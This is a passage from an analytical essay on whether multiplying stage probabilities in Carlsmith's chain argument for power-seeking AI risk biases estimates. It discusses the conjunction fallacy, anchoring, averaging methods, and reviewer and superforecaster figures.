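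How often people make this error depends on how the question is asked. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave a higher figure for the second. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did. That fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Someone who thinks about AI risk by imagining 1,000 possible futures and counting the catastrophic ones may therefore be less likely to make this error. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so their error rates don't show how common the fallacy is in ordinary forecasting.

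*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* argues that people have called these judgments irrational only because they assumed that everyday reasoning should follow probability theory. That may be a fair defence of the students who judged Linda, but it doesn't apply to someone who gives a probability for AI catastrophe and checks it by multiplying other probabilities, because they have already accepted the rules of probability theory.

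A better defence is that a detailed description can give people new information. Lu discusses Bovens and Hartmann's argument that a detailed report can rationally seem more believable if it affects how reliable the listener thinks its source is. A reader might put the probability of AI catastrophe at 3%, read a careful chain of argument, and then assign stage probabilities that multiply to 5%. This is coherent if the reader also raises the original 3% estimate to at least 5%.

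The last objection is that conjunction errors come from random noise, but noise doesn't explain the marble results well. Random mistakes do raise low probabilities more than middling ones, as with the person who misclassifies some of the futures they imagine, and combinations of events usually have lower probabilities than single events. On average, students gave about 83% for draws with a true probability of 95%. A person who misclassified about 13% of cases would make that error, but would also judge a 25% chance to be about 32% and a 10% chance to be about 21%. These estimates are 7 and 11 points too high, while the students overestimated the pairs by 17 to 18 points on average.

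If noise caused the conjunction errors, the least consistent students should have made the most errors. Nilsson and colleagues found almost no relationship between consistency and errors in their first experiment. In their second, among students who could see their own estimates, those who made conjunction errors on more than 90% of the pairs gave the most consistent answers, so they seem to have been following an incorrect rule.

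### Other reasons for a holistic estimate below the product

Suppose a person's stage probabilities multiply to 5%, but they put the overall risk at 3%. One explanation, from support theory, is that the bare idea of an AI catastrophe brought too few routes to mind, in which case the 3% is probably too low. There are at least three other explanations, and under two of them the 3% may be the better figure.

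The person may be using base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. People have feared many new technologies, and none has ended civilisation. If this record is relevant, it should lower some of the stage probabilities too, and someone who considers it only when judging the overall risk will get a product that is too high. But it is hard to say how relevant the record is, because no earlier technology could make plans of its own, and nobody would have survived to record a case of human extinction.

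The person may also distrust specific stories about the future. Carlsmith's own argument seemed to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such predictions were usually wrong, often for reasons that the people discussing them hadn't considered. He called this doubt and his worry about the opinions of his friends and colleagues "outside view" doubts, because they didn't depend on the details of any premise. He tried to allow for both in his stage probabilities, though only "hazily".

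Someone who leaves this kind of doubt out of the stage probabilities may add it at the end. They might reduce a product of 5% to 3% because they think there is a 40% chance that the whole picture is mistaken in a way that rules out the chain. But such a mistake would make at least one of the premises false, so the stage probabilities should already reflect it and the product should also be 3%. The gap then arises because the product is too high. A reader who made the same reduction to Carlsmith's 5% would count some of his doubts twice.

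The third possibility is that the person doesn't want to accept the conclusion. Strong incentives to build advanced AI and the difficulty of making it safe don't sound very alarming, so a person may judge those stages calmly and then recoil from a 5% chance that humanity loses its future. If the reaction is only discomfort, the holistic estimate of 3% is too low. But an implausible conclusion can also be a good reason to doubt an argument. Someone who doubts the argument for that reason should lower whichever stage probabilities now seem too high, because they can't coherently keep all six and the 3% estimate.

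These explanations differ in how the person's holistic estimate should change when they hear a more detailed description of how the catastrophe might happen. According to support theory, it should rise. If they are relying on base rates, it should hardly change, and if they distrust specific stories, it may fall. If they dislike the conclusion, the effect should depend more on how alarming the description is than on how detailed it is.

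## Overall estimates anchored on the product

If someone multiplies six probabilities, gets 5%, and then estimates the risk as a whole, the first number can pull the second toward it. This effect, called anchoring, can bring the overall estimate close to 5% even if the person would have given a different one before multiplying. A small gap may therefore show only that the first estimate influenced the second.

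Suppose a person would have put the chain event at 20% if they had never split it into stages, but their stage probabilities multiply to 5%. They might copy the 5% as their overall estimate. They might make a separate judgment but anchor on the product and give 8%. Or they might decide that 5% can't be right and raise their stage probabilities until the product is 20%.

Suppose two people each have stages that multiply to 5% and a holistic estimate of 20%. One copies the product and reports 5% overall, and the other adjusts the stages until they multiply to 20%. Either way, the product and the overall estimate now match exactly. Both approaches are legitimate, since people who trust their stages more than their hunches should report the product, and people who find the product absurd have a good reason to recheck the stages. But unless they wrote down both original figures, nobody can tell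 afterwards that the two estimates differed fourfold.

### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters, AI researchers and others to review Carlsmith's 2021 draft. Carlsmith published the reviews in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and later added two that are discussed below, Lifland's in 2022 and Levinstein's in 2023. An accompanying table lists each reviewer's stage probabilities and an overall probability of doom by 2070, which was "not necessarily calculated from previous premises". Nine reviewers gave a figure for all six stages.

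| Reviewer | Six stage probabilities (%) | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25, 80, 40, 65, 20, 50 | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30, 80, 15, 50, 30, 75 | 0.41% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77, 90, 75, 90, 95, 98 | 43.5% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75, 65, 65, 80, 50, 90 | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65, 90, 75, 90, 80, 95 | 30.0% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65, 50, 70, 63, 64, 98 | 9.0% | 9% |
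| Tarsney | 55, 80, 50, 40, 50, 80 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75, 20, 0.1, 30, 0.5, 98 | 0.000022% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous | 90, 50, 80, 10, 90, 70 | 2.3% | 2% |

Seven of the overall figures are the product rounded, and Levinstein's is within a point of it. Only Kokotajlo's is far away.

The eight close matches are much too close to be independent judgments. Suppose each product had the typical random error worked out earlier, a factor of 1.9, and each overall figure was a separate holistic estimate, typically off by a factor of 1.5. Even if neither was biased, an overall figure would come within about 13% of its product only one time in seven, and all eight would do so less than one time in a million.

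The questionnaire helps to explain the pattern. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, filled in a copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which shows that reviewers read the report, gave their own probability for each stage, and then saw Carlsmith's six figures and his 5% again before giving an overall probability. This was the probability of catastrophe "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true", which is the same event as the full chain, so the only coherent answer was the product of their stage probabilities.

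Garfinkel replied that his answers implied 0.4%. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, listed the three stages where he disagreed with Carlsmith and calculated an overall probability of about 1.3% using Carlsmith's probability for the first stage, or about 0.5% using his own. Both men gave the product as their overall estimate and, judging by the arithmetic, most of the others probably did too.

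The matches therefore show that eight people gave coherent answers. They are not evidence that multiplying stage probabilities leaves estimates of AI risk unbiased, because most of these people probably never made a holistic estimate that could have differed from the product.

Garfinkel's row in the table shows no gap between his product and his overall estimate, but his holistic estimate may have been much higher. Commenting on the published reviews, he wrote that the 0.4% had surprised him a little, and that he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". If that means 2%, his holistic estimate was about five times the product. That is a gap of 1.6 in log odds, more than twice the gap between 5% and 10%. He was sympathetic to the idea that having so many stages had biased his answer downwards, and Carlsmith replied that he was too.

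Even the 2% may have been influenced by the 0.4%, because Garfinkel had already seen the 0.4% when he recalled what he had expected.

Anchoring can also affect the estimates for individual stages. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40% for the third stage and 65% for the fourth, and thought the 80% for the second seemed right. He may have agreed with all three, but his product still depends partly on Carlsmith's numbers. He may also have made a mistake that a separate holistic estimate might have exposed. At the fifth stage he counted mostly losses of power that would be catastrophic, but at the sixth he gave only a 50% chance that such a loss would be a catastrophe. If he had counted only catastrophic losses at the fifth stage, the sixth should have been 100%, which would have doubled his product to about 1%.

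One reader of the published reviews admitted to having "hopelessly anchored on almost everything in the report". This reader merged the last three stages, as Soares had, and got about 50%, but had expected something like 65% to 85%. So a gap can remain despite anchoring, and can appear even with few stages. We can see this gap only because the reader reported both figures.

A later questionnaire went to 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. According to Carlsmith's October 2023 update of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, it asked whether their product differed significantly from the probability they would have given the same event directly, and in what direction. This was an improvement because somebody who had copied the product could still report a gap. But the forecasters answered after giving all their stage probabilities,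 and the question began by explaining why a product might be too low. The product could pull their answers towards agreement, while the explanation could encourage them to report a higher direct estimate.

### Kokotajlo's 65%

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave an overall estimate of 65%, compared with a product of 43.5%. The ratio is only 1.5, but the gap in log odds is 0.88, which is larger than the gap between 5% and 10%.

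Carlsmith said in the discussion of the reviews that he was more pessimistic than the product of his stage probabilities implied, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. His table also mentions an argument from "minimal deference to pessimists", which suggests that he gave some weight to the opinions of people more worried than himself. Their opinions are a reason to raise an estimate, but they have nothing to do with multiplication, so a person who finds them persuasive should raise the stage probabilities as well.

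Omitted routes are a poor explanation for the gap. The question Kokotajlo answered was about the chain event, which excludes them. Even if he included them, they would have to add 21.5 percentage points to explain the gap. By his figures, in 33.5% of futures the advanced systems become feasible but a later step in the chain fails. If all the extra risk came from those futures, about 64% of them would have to end in catastrophe, which is higher than the 57% his stages give for all futures in which the systems are feasible.

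The multiple-stage fallacy fits Kokotajlo's numbers better. If he kept 77% for the first stage, the other five would have to average about 97% for the product to reach 65%, and he gave them between 75% and 98%. Someone really that pessimistic might well hesitate to write down 97% five times, and his stages are all likely enough for this reluctance to matter.

But his stage probabilities could also be right and his 65% too high. Soares was the only other reviewer whose listed objections included the fallacy, and he also went above his product. He thought his product of 77% was a bit too low, partly because of the fallacy, and the table lists his overall estimate as above 77%. Perhaps the fallacy lowered everyone's product and only these two noticed. Or perhaps believing in the fallacy led them to go above products that needed no correction.

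### How much of a gap anchoring can hide

A simple model treats the reported estimate as a weighted average, in log odds, of the product and the holistic estimate the person would have given without seeing it. If *w* is the weight on the product:

reported log odds = *w* × log odds of product + (1 − *w*) × log odds of unanchored estimate

With an unanchored estimate of 20%, a product of 5% and a weight of 70% on the product, this gives:

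0.7 × (−2.94) + 0.3 × (−1.39) = −2.48

Log odds of −2.48 correspond to a probability of 7.7%. The unanchored estimate was four times the product, but the reported estimate is only about one and a half times the product. Anchoring reduces the gap in log odds from 1.56 to 0.47. In general, the reported gap equals the original gap multiplied by 1 − *w*.

| Weight on the product | Reported estimate | Reported gap in log odds |
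|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.56 |
| 30% | 13.5% | 1.09 |
| 50% | 10.3% | 0.78 |
| 70% | 7.7% | 0.47 |
| 90% | 5.8% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 5% | 0 |

Rounding can finish the job. A person who gives estimates in multiples of 5% would turn 5.8% into 5% and report no gap.

A reader can't confidently infer someone's unanchored estimate, because nobody observes how much weight they gave the product. If someone reports a product of 5% and an overall estimate of 10%, their unanchored estimate was 10% if they ignored the product, 19% if they gave it half the weight, and 39% if they gave it 70%.

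In this model, anchoring shrinks a gap but never reverses it, so the remaining gap is a lower bound on the gap without anchoring. That conclusion depends on people moving their overall estimates towards the product. Someone who distrusts multiplication might deliberately move away from the product, which would make the gap larger than their unprompted judgment supports.

Giving weight to the product isn't necessarily a mistake. The product contains information, and a person who trusts their stage estimates and their holistic judgment equally might sensibly settle on a figure between the two. That figure could be more accurate than either alone, but it couldn't serve as an independent check on the product because it is partly based on the product.

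### Experiments on anchoring and order

The 70% is an illustration, but experiments give some idea of how strong anchoring can be. In the best-known one, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimates were 25% and 45%. In log odds, the estimates differed by about a third as much as the numbers on the wheel, which suggests that people gave a weight of about a third to an obviously irrelevant number. With the same weight, a product of 5% would lower a 20% overall estimate to 13%. People have much better reasons to take their own product seriously than a number from a wheel, so a heavier weight is plausible.

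The Many Labs project, in which dozens of research groups repeated well-known psychology experiments, later found strong anchoring too. Participants saw a high or low figure, with no wheel involved, before they estimated quantities such as the population of Chicago.

Anchoring can also push a holistic estimate up. Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1974 that people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen because they start from the probability of a single event and adjust too little. Someone who has seen Carlsmith's stage probabilities, all 40% or more, but hasn't multiplied them could overestimate the chance that all the stages happen. Once they know the product, they could also start from that much lower number.

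In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012) tested whether judging the parts first changes the judgment of the whole. They recruited 39 participants online and gave them 16 pairs of real possibilities in politics, economics, science, sport and entertainment. One pair was a terrorist attack with a nuclear weapon in the next decade and a substantial decrease in terrorism over the same period. For each pair, participants estimated the probability of each event and of both together, judging the combination first in half of the trials and last in the other half.

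The researchers counted a set of three answers as incoherent if it implied a negative probability for any combination of the two events happening or not happening. This criterion covers more than the conjunction fallacy. Someone who gives 70% and 75% for two events and 40% for both hasn't committed that fallacy, but the figures imply a −5% chance that neither happens.

Participants gave incoherent estimates in 56% of trials overall. Estimating the parts before the combination helped a little, lowering the rate from 62% to 51%. Participants also judged the combination faster in that order, in about 7.5 seconds instead of nearly 13.

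Many participants seem to have estimated the probability of both events by choosing a number between the probabilities of each. On average they gave 15% for the United States adopting an open border policy, 46% for it making English the official language, and 26% for both. In 28% of trials, though, their answer for both events was close to the product of their answers for each.

Those products were coherent but usually wrong, because Khemlani and colleagues had deliberately chosen events that affect each other. The average estimates for the nuclear attack and the decrease in terrorism were 39% and 27%, which multiply to 10.5%. An attack would make a decrease less likely, so the probability of both should be below 10.5%, but the average estimate for both was 26%.

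The experiment makes the reviewers' overall estimates look even less like independent judgments. Half of the participants' answers were incoherent even after they had estimated the parts, while eight of nine reviewers gave an overall estimate almost exactly equal to the product of their six numbers. The online participants were a different sort of group and on average chose to spend only seconds on each answer, but the simplest explanation is still that the reviewers calculated their overall estimates.

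### Published figures and response formats in the 2022 tournament

A forecaster can also anchor on a product that someone else calculated. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to an account Williams wrote with the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters. The background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of which were 5%.

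One tournament participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, thought many others had anchored on Toby Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure. This participant believed the others saw those figures as the "doomer" position and didn't want to sound even crazier. Another recalled that some forecasters, perhaps an eighth of the group, had imitated Carlsmith's chain with their own numbers. Some of the tournament's forecasts may therefore be versions of Carlsmith's chain rather than holistic estimates to compare with his product.

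These are recollections, and the results only partly fit them. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, fairly close to the published 5%, but the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Either the published figures had little influence on the superforecasters, or the superforecasters would have gone even lower without them. The experts may also have been near 5% because they already shared the views of the people who published that figure. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

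In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes how one prominent person's guess of 5% could spread. Later forecasters could start from it or defer to it, and their estimates would then look like independent support for it.

The institute also found that the format in which people answer can change their estimates by far more than any gap discussed so far. It surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates for 2100 were a 5% chance of human extinction and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

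The estimates for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. titotal attributes the change to anchoring and points out that anchoring could work in either direction. The lightning example may have pulled the second set of answers down, or the percentage format may have pulled the first set up, because everyday percentages are rarely below 1%. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, would probably be less affected, but nobody gave them both versions.

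If percentages draw people towards familiar numbers, that alone could create a gap between the product and the overall estimate. Garfinkel's stage probabilities were all between 15% and 80%, where percentages feel natural, but their product was 0.4%. If he had estimated the whole risk directly, he might have stopped at 2% because smaller percentages feel strange. The 2% would then be too high and the stage estimates fine, although he and Carlsmith both suspected that the error was in the stage estimates.

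## Gaps created by combining many people's estimates

A group of forecasters can show a gap even when every member's estimates are coherent. People usually summarise a group's forecasts by taking the median (middle) answer to each question separately. The medians for different stages can come from different people, so their product may not equal the group's median holistic estimate.

Suppose three people each judge two stages and multiply correctly:

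| Person | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 16% |

The median product is 16%, but the two stage medians multiply to 4%. Nobody in the group has made a mistake, but a reader who saw only the bottom row might wrongly suspect the multiple-stage fallacy because of this fourfold gap.

If C had answered 80% and 80% instead, the gap would reverse. C's product would be 64%, and the median product would still be 16%. The median at each stage would be 80%, and multiplying the two medians would give 64%. Most members in this second group gave a low figure at one stage, which lowers their product, but the low figures are at different stages, so neither stage's median is low.

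The nine people who reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave all six probabilities resemble the second group. Their stage medians are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 9.6%. But when each reviewer's probabilities are multiplied separately, the median product is 3.5%, the same as their median overall estimate.

### The superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Open Philanthropy funded a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Twenty-one superforecasters worked alone in September 2022, then discussed the questions on a shared platform. Other superforecasters added forecasts there, and everyone could make final changes in May 2023.

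| Panel | Six stage medians (%) | Product of the medians | Median overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters working alone, September 2022 | 67.5, 85, 50, 30, 13.5, 76.5 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 | 80, 90, 58, 25, 5, 40 | 0.2% | 1% |

In May 2023 the median overall estimate was about five times the product of the medians for the stages, a gap of about 1.6 in log odds. Eight months earlier, it had been about a third of the product. Between the two rounds, the superforecasters seemed to become less worried if judged by the product, which fell, but more worried if judged by the median overall estimate, which rose. The May group included extra people, so some of the change may not reflect anyone changing their mind.

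Three coherent people could have produced all the May medians. Suppose they agree on 80%, 90% and 58% for the first three stages and differ on the rest:

| Person | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 | Product of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
| B | 25% | 24% | 40% | 1.0% |
| C | 10% | 1% | 10% | 0.004% |
| Median | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1.0% |

Some of the real superforecasters may have judged the total directly and arrived at a higher figure than their product. Carlsmith published individual figures for the first round but not for May, and he did not record how people reached their May totals. We therefore can't tell from the difference between 0.2% and 1% whether multiplication lowered anyone's estimate.

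### What the individual answers show

The first-round figures are more informative because each forecaster's total can be set beside their own product. Three of the 21 didn't give a single usable total. One, for example, answered "20% or around 0%". The other 18 divide as follows:

| Overall estimate compared with the person's own product | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| Equal or nearly equal, allowing for rounding | 13 |
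| Higher | 3 |
| Lower | 1 |
| Unclear, because the figures average two forecasts | 1 |

Most of the 13 probably multiplied to get their totals, as most of the reviewers seem to have done. One gave a total of 0.04%, for instance, and another 0.000002%, and it is hard to believe that either got such a number without a calculation.

The forecaster whose total was lower than the product of their stages gave 12% against a product of 16%. The three with higher totals gave 5% against 2.8%, 15% against 0.4%, and 5% against 0.007%. The last two gaps are very large, but they may exist because the forecasters misunderstood the questions. The forecaster with the 0.007% product gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three stages. If they meant these as overall probabilities rather than probabilities given the earlier stages, a total of 5% makes sense. The forecaster with the 0.4% product gave 40%, 15% and 10%,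 which fits this explanation less well.

Averaging can create a gap even in one person's figures. In the unclear case, one forecaster answered every question twice, under two definitions of "strategic awareness", which is part of Carlsmith's first premise. Carlsmith averaged the two answers to each question. The averaged stage probabilities multiply to about 0.005%, while the averaged total is 0.1%. The forecaster's answers may still have been coherent under each definition.

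Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters whether their products differed significantly from their direct estimates. People can disagree about what counts as significant, and an answer of "higher" could mean anything from 1.5 to 100 times the product. Carlsmith quoted the question in his post but did not tally the answers. The 13 close matches can't replace that tally, because someone who reported the product as their total might still have said their direct estimate would have been higher.

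Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' 1%. Their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust their track record on such long-term questions. He also regarded the last stage, where their median was 40% against his 95%, as largely a matter of ethics. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of the May medians from 0.2% to 0.5%, so that stage accounts for only part of the disagreement.

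### Totals with different dates and definitions

The superforecasters also answered separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their May medians were 40% for AGI by 2070 and 6% for an existential catastrophe by 2200 from losing control of AGI, if it arrived by 2070. The product of these medians is 2.4%, more than twice their 1% for Carlsmith's six premises.

The 2.4% covers 130 more years than the 1% and includes losses of control that don't satisfy all six premises. But it leaves out some catastrophes that the 1% includes, because Carlsmith's first premise can be true without AGI. The superforecasters gave that premise 80%, twice their figure for AGI by the same date. Carlsmith pointed out that the two figures are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he questioned whether that justifies such a large gap. Since the 2.4% is a product of medians, it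 might also differ from the median the group would have given for the combined event.

Other superforecasters were much less confident about AGI. Those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave it a 13% chance by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. They were asked about a world in which cheap AI could fully replace human labour. The choice of panel and the definition of AGI can therefore change an estimate by as much as the gaps people want to explain.

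Samotsvety, a forecasting group co-founded by Eli Lifland, discussed Carlsmith's report section by section in 2022. Its members published holistic estimates but no probabilities for his six stages, so the gap can't be calculated. The combined estimate from eleven members was a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came before advanced AI systems. Individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

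The group's members also gave 73% for AGI by 2100 and 38% for an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. The product is 28%, which is close to 25%, but this is not evidence that the members were coherent. The 38% is conditional on AGI by 2070, not 2100, and covers any existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse.

### How averaging hid a gap in one survey

Combining estimates can also hide gaps between an individual's chained product and their holistic estimate. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), a health economist who writes as Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They gave probabilities for six stages, based on Carlsmith's, between the invention of AGI and a catastrophe. They also directly estimated the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

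Froolow averaged the answers using the geometric mean of odds, which means averaging the respondents' log odds and converting the result back to a probability. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, and the averages for the six stages multiplied to 18.7%. For the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Froolow concluded that people's responses were "quite internally valid".

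In the discussion under the essay, Froolow also multiplied each person's own stages before averaging, which gave a very different answer.

| Method | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average the direct estimates | 23.2% | – |
| Average each stage, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's stages, then average | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The fair comparison is between 23.2% and 2.3%, because both average one figure per person in the same way. Their difference in log odds is about 2.6, which equals the average of the individual gaps if both averages cover the same people. On average, the odds from respondents' direct estimates were about 13 times the odds from their own stage estimates. Using 18.7% instead of 2.3% makes respondents look far more consistent.

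A few extreme answers could account for much of the average gap. One respondent gave less than 10% at four of the stages, so their product was tiny, and people seldom give direct estimates that small. Some answers were also missing, so the two averages may not cover the same people. The direct question allowed for catastrophes outside the chain, so some of the gap may not reflect inconsistency. Still, this survey is better evidence of a gap within individuals than the superforecasters' medians are.

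The two ordinary means differ for another reason. For two stages, they obey this rule:

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance

Covariance is positive when people who give a high probability at one stage tend to give a high probability at the other. In the example that opened this section, the mean estimate for each stage is 40%, so the product of the means is 16%. The mean of the three products is 12%, because the covariance is minus 4 percentage points. In Froolow's survey, the mean product was 17.3% and the product of the means was 9.7%, which suggests that pessimists tended to be pessimistic throughout the chain.

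This correlation between people's opinions is different from dependence between the stages themselves. Even if each person allowed for that dependence perfectly, the product of the group's means would still be wrong as a summary of their individual products.

### Which average to bet on

Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, not 18.7%. It came from a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each stage, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of odds of these products was 1.6%, their ordinary mean was about 9.7%, and about half of them were below 3%. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and that people interested in AI were overestimating the danger.

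The products are lopsided because one very low answer can make a whole product tiny, and a very high answer at another stage can't offset it. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth stage at 100% doesn't change that. The geometric mean is especially sensitive to tiny products. When Froolow followed a reader's suggestion and dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers at each stage, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

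Several readers objected that 1.6% was the wrong number to bet on. One proposed a game in which a player wins only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The ordinary mean of those two chances is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 9%.

Suppose the player gains $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise. Over 1,000 independent games, the player should win about 250, gaining about $20,000 from those and losing about $15,000 on the rest. Someone who used 9% would turn down this bet, which is worth an average of $5 a game. The ordinary mean is therefore right for a bettor who doesn't know which world they are in but knows how likely each one is.

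If we take Froolow's simulated worlds literally, the same reasoning rules out 1.6% as the overall probability. About 7.6% of the worlds had a risk above 35%, and those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35% = 2.7% to the overall probability. The overall probability is the ordinary mean of the risks across all the simulated worlds, which is 9.7%.

But the simulation also mixes different people's answers. A reader illustrated the problem with two forecasters, Aida, who gives 10% at each of six stages, and Bjorn, who gives 99% at each. Aida's product is one in a million and Bjorn's is about 94%. If each is equally likely to be right about all six stages, the chance of catastrophe is 47%. If a separate coin flip decides who is right at each stage, the chance is 2.6%. Combining their two products using the geometric mean of odds gives 0.4%.

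A bettor who gave equal weight to each respondent's full set of answers would use 17.3%, the mean of the individual products, rather than 9.7%. Froolow accepted that correlated answers were the essay's biggest weakness, but thought the spread of possible risks mattered more than any single average. That is reasonable for planning, since preparations for a 1% risk and a 50% risk may differ considerably, but it doesn't make 1.6% a fair price for a bet.

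The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when forecasters have different evidence about the same question. The researcher Jaime Sevilla recommended it as the default for combining people's forecasts, citing two large evaluations in which it did better than the ordinary mean and the median. He preferred the ordinary mean for combining models whose assumptions can't all be true, which is closer to Aida and Bjorn's situation.

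For the superforecasters' first round, the choice between median and mean matters more than the gap between product and total. The 18 usable totals have a median of about 0.3% and a mean of 2.6%, roughly ten times as high. A bettor who thought each of the 18 equally likely to be right would use the mean. Much of the mean comes from two people whose totals were 37 and 700 times their own products. Replacing their totals with those products would cut the mean to about 1.5% and hardly change the median.

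## Tests that would separate the explanations

The possible causes of a gap differ in what should happen when a researcher changes the question.

| Explanation | Change | What should happen if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted routes | Ask about the chain event and the catastrophe event separately | The holistic estimate is above the product only for the catastrophe event |
| Anchoring | Put the overall question to a separate random group that hasn't seen the stages | The gap grows |
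| Caution about high probabilities | Merge stages, or split them further | The product rises when stages merge and falls when they split |
| Neglected dependence | Ask for stage probabilities within each worldview, then average the products | The product rises if the stages share a cause, and falls if early stages provoke resistance to later ones |
| Conjunction fallacy | Add a vivid detail that makes the event narrower | The holistic estimate rises, although it should fall |
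| Aggregation | Compare each person's overall estimate with their own product | The gap disappears |
| Random error | Ask again in different words, or some weeks later | The gap changes size and often direction |

A worldview here is a broad picture of how hard the problem is, like the fragile and sturdy worlds in the earlier example. The added detail has to make the event narrower, because a fuller description of the same event can justify raising an estimate.

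### An invented survey

Suppose a researcher randomly divides 6,000 forecasters into six groups of 1,000. The chain has five stages and ends in catastrophe. All the numbers are made up.

| Group | Task | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Judge the five stages, see the product, then estimate the chance of catastrophe | Product 5%, overall 8% |
| B | Estimate the chance of catastrophe without seeing the stages | 14% |
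| C | Estimate the chance that all five stages happen, without judging each one | 10% |
| D | Same as C, but the disaster must also begin with an attack on a power grid | 12% |
| E | Judge the same chain as two larger stages | Product 6.6% |
| F | Judge the five stages in a fragile world and again in a sturdy one | Average product 8.9% |

In group A, the median answer at each stage is 50%, so the stage medians multiply to 3.1%. That is 0.99 lower in log odds than the overall estimate of 8%. Multiplying each person's own stage answers and then taking the median gives 5%, which reduces the gap to 0.50. About half of the original gap therefore came from taking the median at each stage before multiplying.

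Group B never saw a product and estimated 14%, which is 1.13 higher in log odds than group A's product. In group A, anchoring had reduced that gap by more than half.

Group C's estimate is 4 points lower than group B's because it leaves out catastrophes outside the chain. Those 4 points require a 4.4% chance of catastrophe when the chain fails, which is plausible, but they don't explain why estimates for the same event still differ, at 5% and 10%.

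Group F explains most of the remainder. Its typical member thinks the two worlds are equally likely and gives each stage 70% in the fragile world and 40% in the sturdy one. The products are 16.8% and 1.0%, which average 8.9%. Someone who didn't distinguish the two worlds would give every stage 55% and get 5%, the same as group A's result.

Group E's answer is harder to interpret. Merging the stages raised the product from 5% to 6.6%. Excessive caution at each stage would cause a rise, but so would neglected dependence, because people who judge two or three stages together can allow for the connection between them. In this example, neglected dependence would produce exactly 6.6%. If caution had caused the whole shortfall from 8.9% instead, the two-stage product would have been about 7.1%, which a survey could hardly distinguish from 6.6%. Asking about each world separately does distinguish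 the two explanations, because caution would also lower the answers within each world, and group F's average would have stayed near 5%.

Group D gave a higher probability than group C to a narrower event, so group C's 10% may also be a little high. Correcting the product to 8.9% leaves little of the gap to explain.

Such a survey needs large groups. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log odds, the difference between the averages of two groups of 100 has a standard error of about 0.21, which is about as large as the difference between 10% and 12%. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.07.

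The survey could show why the figures differ, but not which method is more accurate. For that, researchers need questions with known answers.

### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) made this comparison with 36 people in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*. Participants forecast real events in the near future, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar within two months. They estimated the probabilities of combinations of events directly. They also estimated probabilities for the separate events, including conditional ones, and the researchers combined these using the rules of probability.

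The combined forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. Participants' direct forecasts of combinations were also about as good as their forecasts of single events. This weakens the usual argument for decomposition, which depends on the parts being easier to judge.

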